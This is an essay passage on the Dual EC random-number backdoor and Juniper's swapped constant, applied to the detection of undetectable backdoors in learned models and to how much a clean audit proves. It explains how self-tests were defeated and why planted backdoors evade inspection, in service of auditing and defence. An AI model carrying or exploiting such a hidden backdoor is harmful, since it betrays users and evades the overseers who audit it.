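In 2012 somebody replaced the point Q in Juniper's source code with a different one. Official releases carried the new Q until December 2015, when Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that the output before and after the change appeared cryptographically indistinguishable, so no testing of the output could have exposed the change. They also bought a router, installed a Q whose key they knew, and decrypted individual connections using only the recorded traffic from each.

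Replacing a single constant, Q, was enough for the intruder to take over whatever access the design allowed. The intruder did not need to know the key to Juniper's original Q, or even whether anyone had one. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

### What the record proves about intent

Strong evidence shows that the NSA supplied the generator and its points, that the design allows a backdoor, and that the backdoor works in practice. Bernstein and colleagues describe experiments on web encryption software in which researchers again replaced the points with ones whose key they knew. A 16-processor cluster recovered the generator's state from one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and from another in about an hour.

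We can still only infer that the NSA kept d and meant to use it. Nobody has publicly produced d for the standard points, and in 2015 Kelsey still wrote that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen them with a backdoor. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow. His account doesn't explain why Johnson could not discuss a safer Q or why, if the Reuters report is right, the NSA would pay a company to make Dual EC its default. A deliberate backdoor seems by far the most likely explanation, but the case for it rests on emails, leaked memos and press reports.

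The Juniper change is different because Juniper called the code unauthorised. Public evidence does not establish who made the change or whether they decrypted anything.

### What carries over to learned models

The official tests checked whether a product's outputs matched the correct outputs for the NSA's points, so a product passed by reproducing the suspect generator exactly. Juniper's intruder changed the expected answer in the router's self-test along with Q, so that test passed too. A bank would have the same problem if it judged Snoogle's loan model by comparing it with another Snoogle model.

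The useful clues came from the design and its history. Shumow and Ferguson noticed an unexplained constant, and Juniper's reviewers found an unauthorised change. The equivalent questions for a learned model are who chose the random numbers, who changed the training program, and what reason they gave. Certified randomness for a model's starting weights would serve the same purpose that a verifiably random Q would have served in Dual EC.

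These clues are much harder to find in a neural network. Dual EC's specification is short enough for a mathematician to check line by line, so an unexplained curve point stands out. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can explain most of them individually, even when the training was honest. Dual EC also had human designers, whose emails and meetings could leave records that might leak. If ordinary training gave a predictor a bias that nobody intended, there would be no records of anyone planning it.

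Exploiting Dual EC also requires someone who holds the key and can intercept traffic. Without that person, its numbers work almost as well for users as any other generator's and favour no particular outcome. The case therefore shows that a secret can stay hidden through years of use and expert scrutiny, but it is not an example of hidden steering.

### Has anyone found one in a deployed model?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a cryptographically hidden backdoor in a deployed learned model. In the working examples in the research literature, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The absence of confirmed cases is based on what people have reported, not on a systematic inspection of deployed models.

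The lack of a confirmed case would be stronger evidence against such backdoors if the available searches were likely to find them. Suppose one deployed model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and an inspection never raises a false alarm. If the inspection would find 90 per cent of backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability that the inspected model has one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If it would find only 2 per cent, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,020. An efficient inspection does no better than guessing against a backdoor that meets the cryptographic definition, so a clean result leaves the probability almost unchanged.

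A leak, a confession or a captured trigger could still expose a backdoor, but that can take years. The Snowden reports came seven years after the Dual EC standard, and Juniper shipped the intruder's Q for more than three years. Goldwasser and colleagues published the first undetectable backdoors for learned models only in 2022.

There are better reasons to think such backdoors are rare. Some constructions are too inefficient to use, and others work only for unusual networks. Anyone with enough access to plant one could often get the same result more easily, for instance by changing the ordinary software that acts on the model's answers. These reasons concern what attackers are likely to do, and they would weaken if the methods became more efficient.

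A clean result is stronger evidence when the audit is for steering. If the auditor has enough labelled cases to detect a given amount of steering 90 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, finding nothing cuts the odds of steering at that level by a factor of more than nine. Getting this evidence requires someone to collect the outcomes and run the test.
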